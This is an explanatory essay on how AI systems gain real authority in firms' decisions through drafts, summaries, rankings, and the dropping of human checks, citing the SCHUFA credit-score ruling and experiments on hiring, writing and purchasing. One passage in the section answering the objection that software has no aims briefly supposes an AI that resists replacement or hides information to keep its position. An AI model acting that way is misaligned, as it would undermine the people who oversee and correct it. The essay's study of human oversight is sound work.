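The attentive buyer approves the agent's good proposals and overturns three quarters of the bad ones. She treats the agent as a source of evidence, and it would lose most of its influence over the outcome if its proposals got worse. The inattentive buyer overturns 15% of the good proposals and 15% of the bad ones, so a proposal's quality doesn't affect whether she signs it. Both score 85% on the test. To tell them apart, a firm could ask a colleague to judge the disputed orders afterwards without knowing which supplier the agent had proposed.

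The buyer's independent choice is the hardest thing to measure, because normally nobody sees what she would have done without the agent. The firm could pick one order in ten at random and have her write down her choice before she sees the agent's proposal. But people may defend a choice more stubbornly once they have written it down, which would make the agent look less powerful than it is on ordinary days. She would also have to work from the original bids, because the AI's summary would influence her choice and the count would miss some disagreements. Experiments that randomly assign people to work with or without AI suggestions avoid part of this difficulty.

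Bader, writing for the World Economic Forum, more modestly recommends recording what a system ranked, filtered, summarised or set as the default. These records can't replace the buyer's own choice, though, and getting that choice from the buyer takes some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

Decision power is real authority weighted by the stakes of each decision. The stakes are the difference in value between the two choices, not the price of the order. A €4,000 order has almost nothing at stake if two suppliers offer the same seals on the same terms. Suppose the choices differed by €40 in each of the 85 disagreements the agent won, and by €2,000 in each of the 15 the buyer won. The agent then settled €3,400 of the €33,400 at stake, or about 10%. If the amounts were reversed, it would have settled more than 99%.

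Percentages also leave out scale. An AI that prevails in 85% of disagreements at one purchasing desk has far less decision power than one that does so across a national bank's loans. Many stakes aren't monetary either. Somebody has to judge how a late delivery compares with a lost job, so no formula can produce a single neutral figure for decision power.

### Hard cases

A trusted human adviser can easily pass the test. If the buyer nearly always follows an experienced engineer's advice on motors when they disagree, the engineer has real authority over motors. Aghion and Tirole had people like this in mind, so the separation of real from formal authority is not new. But the engineer advises one firm and can lose his job over bad advice. A software vendor may sell the same ranking to thousands of firms and be accountable to each only under a contract.

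A thermostat acts all day without approval, but in an ordinary home it has no real authority over the temperature. When the occupant wants 22 degrees and the dial is set to 19, she turns the dial and gets 22. If her landlord has locked the dial, she loses every disagreement to the landlord, who chose the setting, and not to the thermostat. An automatic device can therefore carry out the decisions of someone with real authority without having any itself. The same is true of a fixed rule for reordering seals, where real authority belongs to whoever can change the rule's numbers.

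If an AI always predicts exactly what the buyer would choose, it could place every order in the firm and there would still be no disagreements for the test to count. In one sense she has lost nothing, because she would have placed the same orders herself. But that is true only while the predictions stay accurate, and if she never looks at the orders, she won't notice when the predictions go wrong. The firm could check whether she would notice by inserting a few proposals it knows she would reject. If she signs those as well, the agent already has control, even though it has never used it against her wishes. The test should therefore cover hypothetical disagreements as well as actual ones.

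### The objection that software has no aims

Some readers will object that a system without aims of its own can't hold power. Power commonly means being able to get what one wants despite other people's resistance. A spreadsheet wants nothing, so on this view it has no power, and saying that it does confuses a tool with a person.

Real authority, as defined here, concerns which option is chosen and doesn't depend on wanting anything. A firm can arrange its work so that software's output settles the choice. If power is defined to include wanting something, software that wants nothing has no power, but it can still have real authority. Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) make the same separation in *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*. They write that authority can attach to a machine's output through delegation and an organisation's rules, even if the machine has no human-like understanding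 of its role. They treat this as a possibility for researchers to investigate and warn against inferring human intentions from it.

The objection does have force on the question of whose aims the output serves. A locked thermostat serves the landlord's aims, and commercial AI partly serves the vendor's. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI and calls the result stacked delegation. A firm delegates judgement to a system, but the vendor has already limited what the system will recommend. The firm can't renegotiate those limits, yet its managers still have to answer for the decisions made within them.

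Park tested this by giving language models 20 business scenarios with two options each, then changing the context to see whether their recommendations changed. One comparison used Meta's Llama model before and after alignment training, in which a vendor trains a model towards values such as safety and honesty. After this training, Llama was much less able to change its recommendation, even when the new context gave a legitimate reason to do so. Leading commercial models were about as rigid or more so, but the cause is less certain because outsiders can't compare them with versions from before alignment training. Customers should want some of this rigidity, since a model that a manager could persuade to ignore safety would be dangerous. The scenarios show that vendors' choices can limit a firm's options, but not how often those limits affect an ordinary purchase.

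In other cases, the output may serve no goal that anyone deliberately chose. If the supplier ranking still weighs price against delay using a figure from the vendor's early demonstration, that figure may determine which suppliers get thousands of orders. The buyer does not seem to be in control here, and the vendor seems only slightly more so.

Evidence that an AI has real authority does not show that it will try to keep that authority. Whether it will depends largely on its aims. A ranking program with no aims will not resist replacement by the firm or hide information to keep its position.

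### The SCHUFA judgment

European law has addressed a version of this question for credit scores. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" if those decisions have legal effects on them or affect them similarly significantly. A firm might think it can avoid this rule by having an employee sign off on the decision at the end.

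*OQ v Land Hessen* (Court of Justice of the European Union, C-634/21, 2023) concerned a woman whom a lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private German company that estimates how likely people are to repay. When she asked SCHUFA what it knew about her, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose the factors or their weights. SCHUFA also argued that its business customers made the actual decisions. A court in Wiesbaden asked the EU court whether calculating the score could itself count as an automated decision.

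The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself a decision under the GDPR if the score plays a determining role in whether a bank grants a loan. The word "decision" in the GDPR is broad enough to include a calculated probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. The score also significantly affected the woman it rated, because the Wiesbaden court had found that banks refuse loans to consumers with poor scores "in almost all cases". Automated decisions with significant effects are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented.

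The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the bank could not explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The judges looked at what determined the outcome in practice rather than at who had formal authority, which is close to asking who had real authority.

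Their evidence was weaker than the disagreement test, however. Refusals would almost always follow poor scores if banks obeyed the score, but also if bank staff read every file and independently reached the same view. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* points out that the court did not presume that scores determine bank decisions in general, and left national courts to establish this case by case.

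This made it hard for rejected customers to prove their case, because they can't see how the bank decides. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), LG Bayreuth, a regional court in Bavaria, presumed that a business which pays for scores is decisively influenced by them unless shown otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe* reports that in September 2025 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the credit agency KSV1870 from calculating and passing on one complainant's scores for automated decisions without consent. Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH (2026), also accepted that a credit report can meet the test if it plays a decisive role in a third party's decision.

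The most important German follow-up came on 21 October 2026, when the Federal Court of Justice overturned four rulings against SCHUFA and sent the cases back. SCHUFA does not have to provide more information for now, but the court made it easier for consumers to prove their case (Hesse, 2026, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*). If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows soon after, courts will presume that the score caused it, so a rejected customer no longer needs the bank's internal documents to show this.

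The same judges held that people have a right to learn how SCHUFA weights its criteria only after a score has done them concrete harm. Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but argues that this limit turns a right to control one's data into a way of containing damage afterwards. The criticism is persuasive as far as public oversight is concerned, because people can examine the score's real authority only once it has harmed them, and those who got their loan can't check whether the score gave them worse terms than a careful banker would have. A new German rule on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026, so the legal position may change again.

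The principle could apply well beyond credit, since a recruiter who rejects nearly everyone with a low AI score is in much the same position as the banks. It would not apply to most of the pump maker's purchases, because the GDPR right belongs to natural persons. A seal manufacturer that keeps losing orders because of a ranking has no claim under it, even if the buyer decides very little herself.

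## How drafts, summaries and rankings shape human decisions

A credit score can determine whether a loan is approved before anyone at the bank opens the file. AI could similarly determine which supplier a buyer chooses, even in the first three steps, when it only drafts, summarises and ranks, and the buyer still makes every choice. At that stage, the AI has real authority only if the buyer would have chosen differently without it. Experimenters can estimate how often AI changes a choice by giving only some people AI help and comparing the two groups' choices.

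Several of these experiments report an effect size called *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers. About 58% of the affected group score above the other group's average when *d* is 0.2, and about 69% do when *d* is 0.5. With no effect, 50% would.

### Drafts

A drafting tool suggests what to say as well as how to say it. If the buyer's tool keeps adding a request for the fastest possible delivery, suppliers will compete on speed. After asking for speed so often, she may also come to think it is what she wants.

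Most later work builds on the experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and hidden instructions steered those suggestions towards one side. Writers given suggestions favouring social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that it is good for society, and critical suggestions had an equally large effect in the other direction (*d* = 0.5).

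Participants' opinions changed less than their writing did. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers, and the effect size (*d*) was about 0.2 in both directions. Laziness explains some of the change in writing, since people who finished quickly followed the model more. But the writing of those who spent four to six minutes on five sentences also shifted, and participants wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion.

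GPT-3 is long out of date, and the slant was deliberately strong. A larger study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, published in March 2026, used newer models and more topics. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. On a five-point scale, those given a biased autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. Reading the AI's arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect on a third group, so the arguments alone don't explain the shift.

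The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about topics such as the death penalty or fracking. Those who wrote with AI suggestions again moved towards the view in those suggestions, while unaided writers did not. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. About three quarters of those with AI help called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

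Both reports stress that attitudes shifted even among people who accepted no suggestions. This is weaker evidence than the main result. The researchers randomly assigned who received suggestions, but participants chose whether to accept them, and those who refused every suggestion may already have held different opinions. The researchers also measured attitudes only shortly after the writing task, so the shift may fade.

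Office workers often write to decide something, and the experiment closest to that situation found that AI suggestions had no clear effect on the decision. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations*, Liu, Lee and Bai (2026) had 672 people write assessments of two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. Autocomplete suggestions described Jennifer with stereotypically masculine traits such as "analytical", stereotypically feminine ones such as "supportive", or neutral ones. The suggestions markedly changed participants' wording, and fewer of those who saw masculine suggestions thought they would enjoy working with her. But 44.6% hired Jennifer after masculine suggestions, 41.5% after neutral ones and 39.7% after feminine ones, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

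The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate effect. By a rough calculation from those shares, the true difference between masculine and feminine suggestions could be anywhere from 4 percentage points against Jennifer to 14 in her favour.

Liu and colleagues did report an effect on pay. Participants offered Jennifer $984 less than John after neutral suggestions, $671 less after feminine ones and $356 less after masculine ones. The first two gaps were statistically significant, but the last was not. That doesn't show that the masculine suggestions closed the gap, because the difference between a significant gap and a non-significant one can itself be due to chance. The gap was also smaller after feminine suggestions than after neutral ones, which one would not expect if stereotypes were driving the effect.

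### Summaries

A summary can influence a decision through what it leaves out or how it presents the rest. Readers can correct a misleading impression by checking the source, but they have to suspect a problem first.

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people mock search results on four disputed health issues. Some pages had an AI summary stressing benefits or harms, at the top or in the middle, and a control group saw none. Seeing a summary shifted attitudes towards its stance by about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* ≈ 0.25).

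The effect on people's intentions was less consistent. Summaries stressing harms changed intentions and support for policies by slightly more than 0.2, but those stressing benefits had no detectable effect on either. Placing the summary at the top strengthened only its effect on attitudes. Summaries stressing benefits were more persuasive to people who knew little about the issue or trusted AI more.

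Order mattered more in a shopping experiment reported in *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 278 people how likely they were to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. Participants rated each product after reading the seller's description, again after an AI summary of customer reviews, and again after four actual reviews. Half saw the reviews before the summary. The researchers rewrote each of Amazon's summaries in a favourable and an unfavourable version, and paired these with favourable or unfavourable reviews.

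An AI summary shifted people's stated likelihood of buying by about 0.8 points on a five-point scale when they read it before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when they read it after. The reviews had much the same influence in either order. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided with the reviews (one participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI"), although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

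This is reassuring only for people who read the reviews. The pump maker's buyer stopped reading bids when the firm introduced summaries, so she is like a participant who leaves after the summary. Wang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center finding that Google users click on fewer links when an AI summary appears.

They also argue that people underestimate how much the summaries influence them. In about 28% of cases, the summary shifted a participant's opinion more than the reviews did, but the participant ranked the reviews as more helpful. Being helpful is different from being influential, though, and someone may reasonably change her mind on the first information she gets and still find the later, more detailed reviews more useful.

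The experiment also involved no real spending, and its rewritten summaries were more one-sided than real ones. It tested the effect of a summary's tone, but not the effect of leaving out a single fact, such as a charge for unreturned pallets. An omission may be harder to correct, because the summary gives the reader no reason to check.

### Rankings

A ranking affects which options a person examines first, and a shortlist removes some from view entirely. In *Improving User Experience with Personalized Review Ranking and Summarization* (2026), 31% of users said they would buy after seeing unranked reviews, 59% after ranked ones and 76% after a personalised summary. These increases are large but hard to interpret, because showing the most relevant reviews first may help people recognise a product they want or persuade them to buy one they don't.

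*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), a University of Washington study, provides the best evidence that a ranking can override people's own choices. In the study, 528 online participants screened applicants for jobs ranging from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each scenario, they had four minutes to pick three of five applicants to interview. Two applicants were White and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had tested the work histories beforehand to make these four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified and served as an attention check.

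Participants did the first scenario without AI. In the next three, they saw simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. They had to pick three people, so unless they failed the check, they always picked more White or more non-White applicants. The table gives the results for the eight high-status jobs.

| AI advice | AI recommendations favouring White applicants | Scenarios in which people picked mostly White applicants |
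|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately pro-White | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately pro-non-White | 26% | 25% |
| Completely pro-White | 100% | 90% |
| Completely pro-non-White | 0% | 9% |

These figures allow a rough version of the disagreement test. Without AI, people picked mostly non-White applicants in about 51% of scenarios. When the AI recommended only White applicants, that fell to about 10%. Assuming the advice pushed nobody in the opposite direction, people followed the AI in roughly 81% of the scenarios where they would otherwise have chosen differently. The figure is the same for the opposite slant. The AI therefore had a great deal of real authority, although participants made every selection themselves.

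However, the study's design made it easy to follow the AI. Because four applicants were equally good, participants lost nothing by letting the recommendation break the tie, and they had to fill every place. They might have rejected the AI's choice if another applicant had been clearly better. The scenario without AI also always came first, so practice could explain part of the change, though the neutral scenarios suggest that it explains little.

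Because these applicants were equally qualified, the employer had almost nothing at stake in choosing between them, but the choice could determine whether an applicant got the job.

*How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?* (Getahun, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary findings that high AI scores raised people's ratings of a job candidate's competence and likeability, and low scores reduced them. High scores helped men more than women, so people added their own bias to the AI's advice.

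### Automation bias and distrust of algorithms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. The hiring experiment doesn't quite demonstrate it, because nothing in any single scenario showed the advice to be wrong. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes a more direct test. Participants classified images in a simulated medical diagnosis task while a fictitious AI gave recommendations, some noticeably mistaken. People followed the mistaken advice and kept making the same kind of error after the AI stopped giving recommendations.

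Researchers have also found the opposite tendency, often called algorithm aversion, in which people give a machine's advice less weight than it deserves. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer and could change theirs. When the AI disagreed, they switched only about 33% of the time. Their caution was justified here, because the AI was biased.

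These results are consistent if AI advice has less effect on people who have already formed a view. People in the face experiment committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, whereas people in the hiring experiment saw the recommendations next to the résumés, before they had formed a view. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern within a single study, where summaries had about half as much effect on people who had already read the reviews.

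People are also less likely to over-rely on AI when a task is easy, and they rely on it less once they notice it is biased, according to earlier studies cited by Wilson and colleagues. In Wilson and colleagues' own experiment, participants who called the AI's advice unimportant changed their choices by 4% on average when the advice fully matched familiar racial stereotypes, but by 49% when it fully reversed them. The researchers suggest that the stereotyped bias was more obvious, though they did not measure whether participants noticed it. The analysis was exploratory, so it needs to be repeated.

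If people resist a bias better when they can see it, that may explain why the warnings in the autocomplete study failed. A writer who is told only that the tool is biased still doesn't know which of its sentences to distrust. The buyer would probably find "this ranking leaves out delivery charges" more useful than "the ranking may contain errors".

The most obvious remedy is for people to form their own view first. Mor Naaman, who worked on both co-writing studies, told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. The buyer could likewise read two of the eight bids before opening the summary. This protection is only partial, because people can gradually adopt an AI's standard even when they usually overrule it. In the face experiment, people's own judgements became more biased over 300 rounds with the AI, even though they rejected most of its corrections.

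As another remedy, Wilson and colleagues had some participants first take an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. This seemed to raise the selection of applicants who didn't fit the stereotype by about 13%, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

### Random errors and shared slants

An AI can change many choices without consistently favouring one option. Suppose the pump maker buys seals from two equally good suppliers, and the ranking changes which supplier gets 100 out of 1,000 orders. If the ranking's errors are random, each changed order is equally likely to go to either supplier, and one will typically get about 10 more of these orders than the other. If the ranking always favours the supplier with the longer product description, that supplier gets all 100. The buyer would find it hard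 to tell from a single order whether the ranking's errors were random or consistently favoured one supplier.

Random errors cancel out only in the totals. If one supplier is better, every mistaken order harms the firm, and a mistake in the other direction the next week doesn't undo that harm. But random errors don't steadily shift business, jobs or opinions in one direction, as a shared bias does. This difference matters more when many people rely on the same model.

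In the hiring experiment, neutral AI advice on high-status jobs left the racial balance of people's selections almost the same as it had been without AI. The advice may still have changed which White and which non-White applicants got interviews, but the analysis counted only the balance between the groups, so it could not detect such changes.

In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, simulated AI suggestions strengthened participants' gender stereotypes when the suggestions were stereotyped and reversed them when the suggestions challenged the stereotype. Liu and colleagues hoped to use this effect for good by having autocomplete describe women as competent. Even if an employer welcomes the result, whoever sets the suggestions gains influence over how its staff describe people.

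In nearly all these experiments, the researchers supplied the slant themselves, so the results show the effects of a slant, not how often ordinary products have one. Other evidence suggests that some do. Wilson and colleagues based their moderate bias on three real language models, which favoured White applicants for high-status jobs in 61% to 84% of comparisons, depending on the other group. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) found that most of the models it tested changed the framing of the original text in about 15% of summaries, and that they tended to play down praise in product reviews. A summariser that regularly played down praise would particularly disadvantage well-liked products. The models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may have smaller or different slants.

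### From online tasks to paid work

Participants in these experiments had little reason to be careful. Jakesch and colleagues paid $1.50 for a task of about six minutes, and nobody had to use the camera or work with the new analyst. In the hiring experiment, people chose the plainly unqualified applicant in 15% of scenarios, and Wilson and colleagues excluded those scenarios. The pump maker's buyer knows her suppliers and will have to explain a late delivery, so she should be harder to steer than the participants were.

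A busy buyer has to work quickly, which could also make her easier to steer. Jakesch and colleagues found the largest effects among people who wrote quickly. Wilson and colleagues consider four minutes realistic for a first screening of five applicants, and they found no sign that people with hiring experience resisted the AI better.

The strongest evidence that AI can have real authority at these early steps therefore comes from rankings of closely matched options. For summaries, the evidence mostly concerns attitudes and stated intentions, and the effects are weaker when people also read the source. For drafts, researchers have shown clear effects on wording and modest effects on opinion, but have not shown an effect on the final decision. This suggests that the supplier ranking deserves more scrutiny than the email assistant, even though the buyer sends the emails and picks the supplier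 herself.

An employee also uses the same tool for months, whereas these participants used it for minutes. If the top-ranked supplier delivers late three times, the buyer may learn to distrust the ranking on delivery. But she only gets this feedback about suppliers she chose. If the ranking puts a better supplier sixth and she never chooses it, she won't see how its seals perform, and nothing will prompt her to question the ranking.

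## Why firms take the next step in delegation

Under the gradual disempowerment hypothesis, most firms whose software already ranks their suppliers will go on to delegate more, because each further step benefits the firm that takes it. This is easy to believe when a tool saves the firm's buyer an hour of typing, but less obvious when she stops checking orders, because her checks exist to prevent losses.

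### The cost of a check

When the agent has prepared an order, a check is worth making only if it costs less than

error rate × share of errors the buyer catches × loss from an error.

Suppose a wrong order costs the pump maker €200 on average, and the buyer catches half of the wrong orders when she checks. If 5% of orders are wrong, each check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × €200 = €5, which justifies spending €3 of her time on it. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1%, each check saves only €1. On 1,000 orders a year, dropping the checks then saves the firm €3,000 of her time and costs it €1,000 in errors she would have caught.

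The break-even point in this example is an error rate of 3%, but it depends on the other numbers. If the software showed the supplier's original terms beside each order and cut the cost of a check to 50 cents, checking would pay even at 1%. Checking would also pay for any order on which a mistake would cost €2,000, since that check is worth €10. A firm can therefore drop most checks and keep the valuable ones, provided it can tell in advance which orders are worth checking.

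The average loss is also hard to estimate when a few errors are very expensive. Suppose one order in 10,000 specifies a seal that fails in customers' pumps and costs the firm €300,000. If the buyer would catch half of these errors too, each check is worth another €15. But a firm that places 1,000 orders a year has about a 90% chance of getting through any one year without such an error, and about a 37% chance of getting through ten. A manager who judged the checks by last year's records would probably conclude they were a waste of money.

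Without checks, the firm also loses track of the error rate. A small firm learns little about that rate from checking only a random sample of orders. If the buyer checked 50 orders a year, she would catch an average of 1.25 errors at a 5% error rate and 0.25 at 1%, too few to tell the two rates apart within the year. A vendor that pooled results from thousands of customers could tell them apart in days.

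Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, works out how a firm could adjust its reliance on AI as evidence of this kind comes in. The firm combines the AI's recommendation with one from an independently validated process, and gives the AI more or less weight as its record changes. In simulations, this did better than simpler rules when the AI was good, improving or fragile, although a rule that cut reliance quickly did better when the AI was consistently poor. So a firm can reduce delegation as well as increase it. But the method needs a second recommendation, and a firm that has stopped making its own choices may no longer have one.

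### Costs that fall on someone else

The loss in the formula is only the part borne by whoever decides whether to check. If the pump maker's customers bear €150 of each €200 loss, a check at a 5% error rate is worth €5 to the firm and its customers together but only €1.25 to the firm, so the firm will drop the check if it costs €3, even though it is worth making for the two together.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds a theory of the whole economy on this problem. It argues that the cost of automating work falls quickly as computing power grows, while the cost of checking that work falls slowly because checking takes human time. More and more work then becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check, and firms gain by deploying AI unchecked while others carry part of the risk. The paper warns that using a second AI as the checker may not help much, because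 it can share the first one's blind spots. The theory gives a clear reason to expect too little checking, but it doesn't measure how much harm firms currently pass on to others.

Recruitment provides a measured example, though the problem there is lost time rather than errors. *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which an AI interviewed job applicants and only some recruiters received its reports. Of the candidates shortlisted with the reports, 46% passed a final interview with a manager who didn't know which recruiters had seen them, compared with 29% of those shortlisted without. Two of the paper's four authors are affiliated with micro1, the platform that runs the AI interviews.

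In this experiment, three quarters of the people invited to an interview never completed it. The 1,108 who did spent 30 to 40 minutes each, or roughly 550 to 740 hours in total, for four advertised positions. An employer that had to pay for those hours would choose more carefully whom to invite.

Delegation can also hurt the firm itself when an employee decides whether to delegate. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model an employee who can do a task herself, delegate it to an AI without checking the result, or delegate it and check. In their main numerical example, she succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 14 units more than failure to her and 26 more to her employer. If she delegates without checking, the AI's lower success rate therefore loses her 1.4 units on average and her employer 2.6.

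Suppose the employee is so bad at spotting the AI's mistakes that checking isn't worth her effort. If doing the task takes 1.3 units of effort, she always does it herself. If it takes 1.5, she always hands it over without checking. She never delegates just a little, because if delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating the next. The employer gives her effort only 30% weight, so when she delegates the 1.5-unit task, it saves 0.45 units but loses 2.6. An employee who was good at spotting mistakes would hand the task over and check the result in both cases. Huang and colleagues also find that a better AI can make some employees less valuable to their employer, because it leads them to stop checking.

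The premise that each step benefits whoever takes it holds in this example, but here the employee takes the step. The pump maker's managers might believe their firm was still at the fourth step, with the buyer approving every order, when she had already moved it to the fifth by signing orders without reading them.

### One check for several steps

A firm can also reduce checking by having the AI do several steps in a row and reviewing only the final result. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can lead the firm to give the AI a step that people do better.

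Their example has three steps. At the purchasing desk, these might be reading the bids, judging whether a substitute seal will do, and writing the order. The table uses their numbers and treats them as minutes.

| Step | Buyer does it | Checking one AI attempt | AI success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the bids | 25 | 25 | 95% |
| Judging the substitute | 6 | 3.5 | 30% |
| Writing the order | 8 | 4 | 90% |

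If she considers each step separately, she should give the AI only the last one, because checking and repeating its attempts at the other two would take longer than doing them herself. The three steps then take 35.4 minutes. But if the AI does all three and she checks only the finished order, each check takes four minutes. The AI gets everything right in about 26% of attempts, so she needs 3.9 checks on average, and the whole job takes 15.6 minutes. The AI fails at the judgement about the substitute 70% of the time, but she hands it over anyway, mainly so that the AI can do all three steps without interruption.

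This works only if she recognises every failure, which Demirer and colleagues assume. If she caught half of them, as in the earlier example, she would spend only 6.4 minutes per order, and about 59% of the orders she signed would be wrong. A firm that measured her time but not her errors would see this as a further improvement.

Demirer and colleagues find some signs of chaining in real work. They combined lists of job tasks with Anthropic's data on how people use Claude, and found that AI is more likely to carry out a given kind of step when it also carries out the steps around it. A language model put many of the tasks in order, but the pattern also appeared in business processes that practitioners had put in order. These are correlations, so they can't show that the reason is a reduced need for checks.

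### When the AI gets the final say

In the examples so far, the buyer can still refuse an order. A firm may instead give the AI the final say, which changes how hard the employee works. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) study this choice in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* by adapting Aghion and Tirole's model of formal and real authority. In the adapted model, the AI shares the firm's interests but doesn't always find the answer, while the employee's interests differ somewhat from the firm's.

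The firm must choose one project. The AI identifies the best one for the firm, worth *B*, with probability *E*, which measures its capability. The employee learns what the projects are worth with probability *e*, which depends on her effort. Her own favourite is worth *b* to her and *αB* to the firm, while the firm's favourite is worth *βb* to her. Whoever has authority chooses first, and the other's proposal goes through only if the first finds nothing. The firm can therefore expect

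human authority: *e·αB* + (1 − *e*)·*E·B*

AI authority: *E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e·αB*.

The employee's own payoffs determine her effort. When she has authority, learning the projects' values gets her *b* instead of the *Eβb* she would expect from the AI's choice. When the AI has authority, what she learns matters only if the AI finds nothing, which happens with probability 1 − *E*. If effort *e* reduces her payoff by *e*²/2 and *b* is 1, her best effort is 1 − *Eβ* when she has authority and 1 − *E* when the AI does. She works less when the AI has authority, and in both cases she works less as the AI improves.

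The table uses *B* = 1, *α* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5. The figures come directly from the payoffs because the simplified condition that Athey and colleagues give for the switch inverts the ratio of the two effort levels.

| AI capability *E* | Effort, human authority | Firm's payoff, human authority | Effort, AI authority | Firm's payoff, AI authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.800 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
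| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.720 | 0.60 | 0.688 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.740 | 0.40 | 0.728 |
| 0.7 | 0.65 | 0.765 | 0.30 | 0.772 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.800 | 0.20 | 0.832 |

When the AI's capability is 0.6, the firm does better if the employee has the final say, but at 0.7 it does better if the AI does. This modest improvement in the software moves authority to the AI and cuts the employee's effort from 0.70 to 0.30. The switch happens at a capability of two thirds, where the firm does equally well either way but the employee's effort halves. Just above that point, the firm gains almost nothing from moving authority and can lose most of what the employee would have found out.

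Payoffs also fall before they rise as the AI becomes more capable. The firm gets 0.80 with no AI and at best 0.772 with an AI of capability 0.7, because the AI contributes less than the firm loses from the employee's reduced effort. The firm is better off with the AI than without it only when the AI's capability is above 0.75. This is why a firm might prefer a weaker AI to a stronger one, or might deliberately install one whose choices its staff dislike, so that staff work harder to avoid those choices.

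Few real firms would reason this way. The example assumes that without AI the employee always finds out what the projects are worth, and it ignores wage savings, a common reason for buying the software. Managers can also reward effort directly. But some evidence supports the drop in effort. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters screened résumés less well because they trusted a high-performing AI too much.

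### When people overrule the software

Whether a firm should let people overrule its software depends on how well they do it. The best-known older evidence, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), is discouraging. It covers 15 firms that introduced a computer-scored test when hiring for simple service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone they liked. Employees hired after a site began using the test stayed about 25% longer.

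The 445 managers differed in how often they hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. Managers who did so one standard deviation more often hired people whose stays were 6% to 7% shorter. If these managers had been acting on good private information, their hires should have stayed longer. Some of the firms also recorded output per hour, and the lower-rated applicants hired over higher-rated ones did not seem to make up for the shorter stays with higher productivity.

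Hoffman and colleagues did not randomly assign discretion, and they saw who was hired but not who turned down an offer. Some managers may have seemed to pass over green applicants who had in fact declined the job. They also warn that managers' judgement may be more useful in skilled jobs. By contrast, Costello, Down and Mehta ran a randomised experiment with 428 lenders that used a machine-generated credit score, and the lenders with more freedom to depart from the score reduced their credit risk more.

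*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) documents both results at one Chinese lender to small businesses. The lender let an AI decide every application from 2021, but brought loan officers back in mid-2023. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers more, and the AI rejected so many applicants that the business couldn't grow. The officers now make the final decision after a meeting of about half an hour. The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans they approved in 2024.

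Chen and colleagues compared the profit on each loan with what the AI's terms would have earned. On average, the officers' changes lowered profit by about 0.5% of the amount lent, but they raised it in 52% of cases. Officers did better when they used information that is hard to put into a database, such as the reason for a lawsuit or whether a borrower's family would help. They did worse when they knew the borrower personally, lagged behind colleagues on approvals, or were deciding late on a Friday with a weekly target to meet. Overload and complicated cases explained more of the variation than either set of factors.

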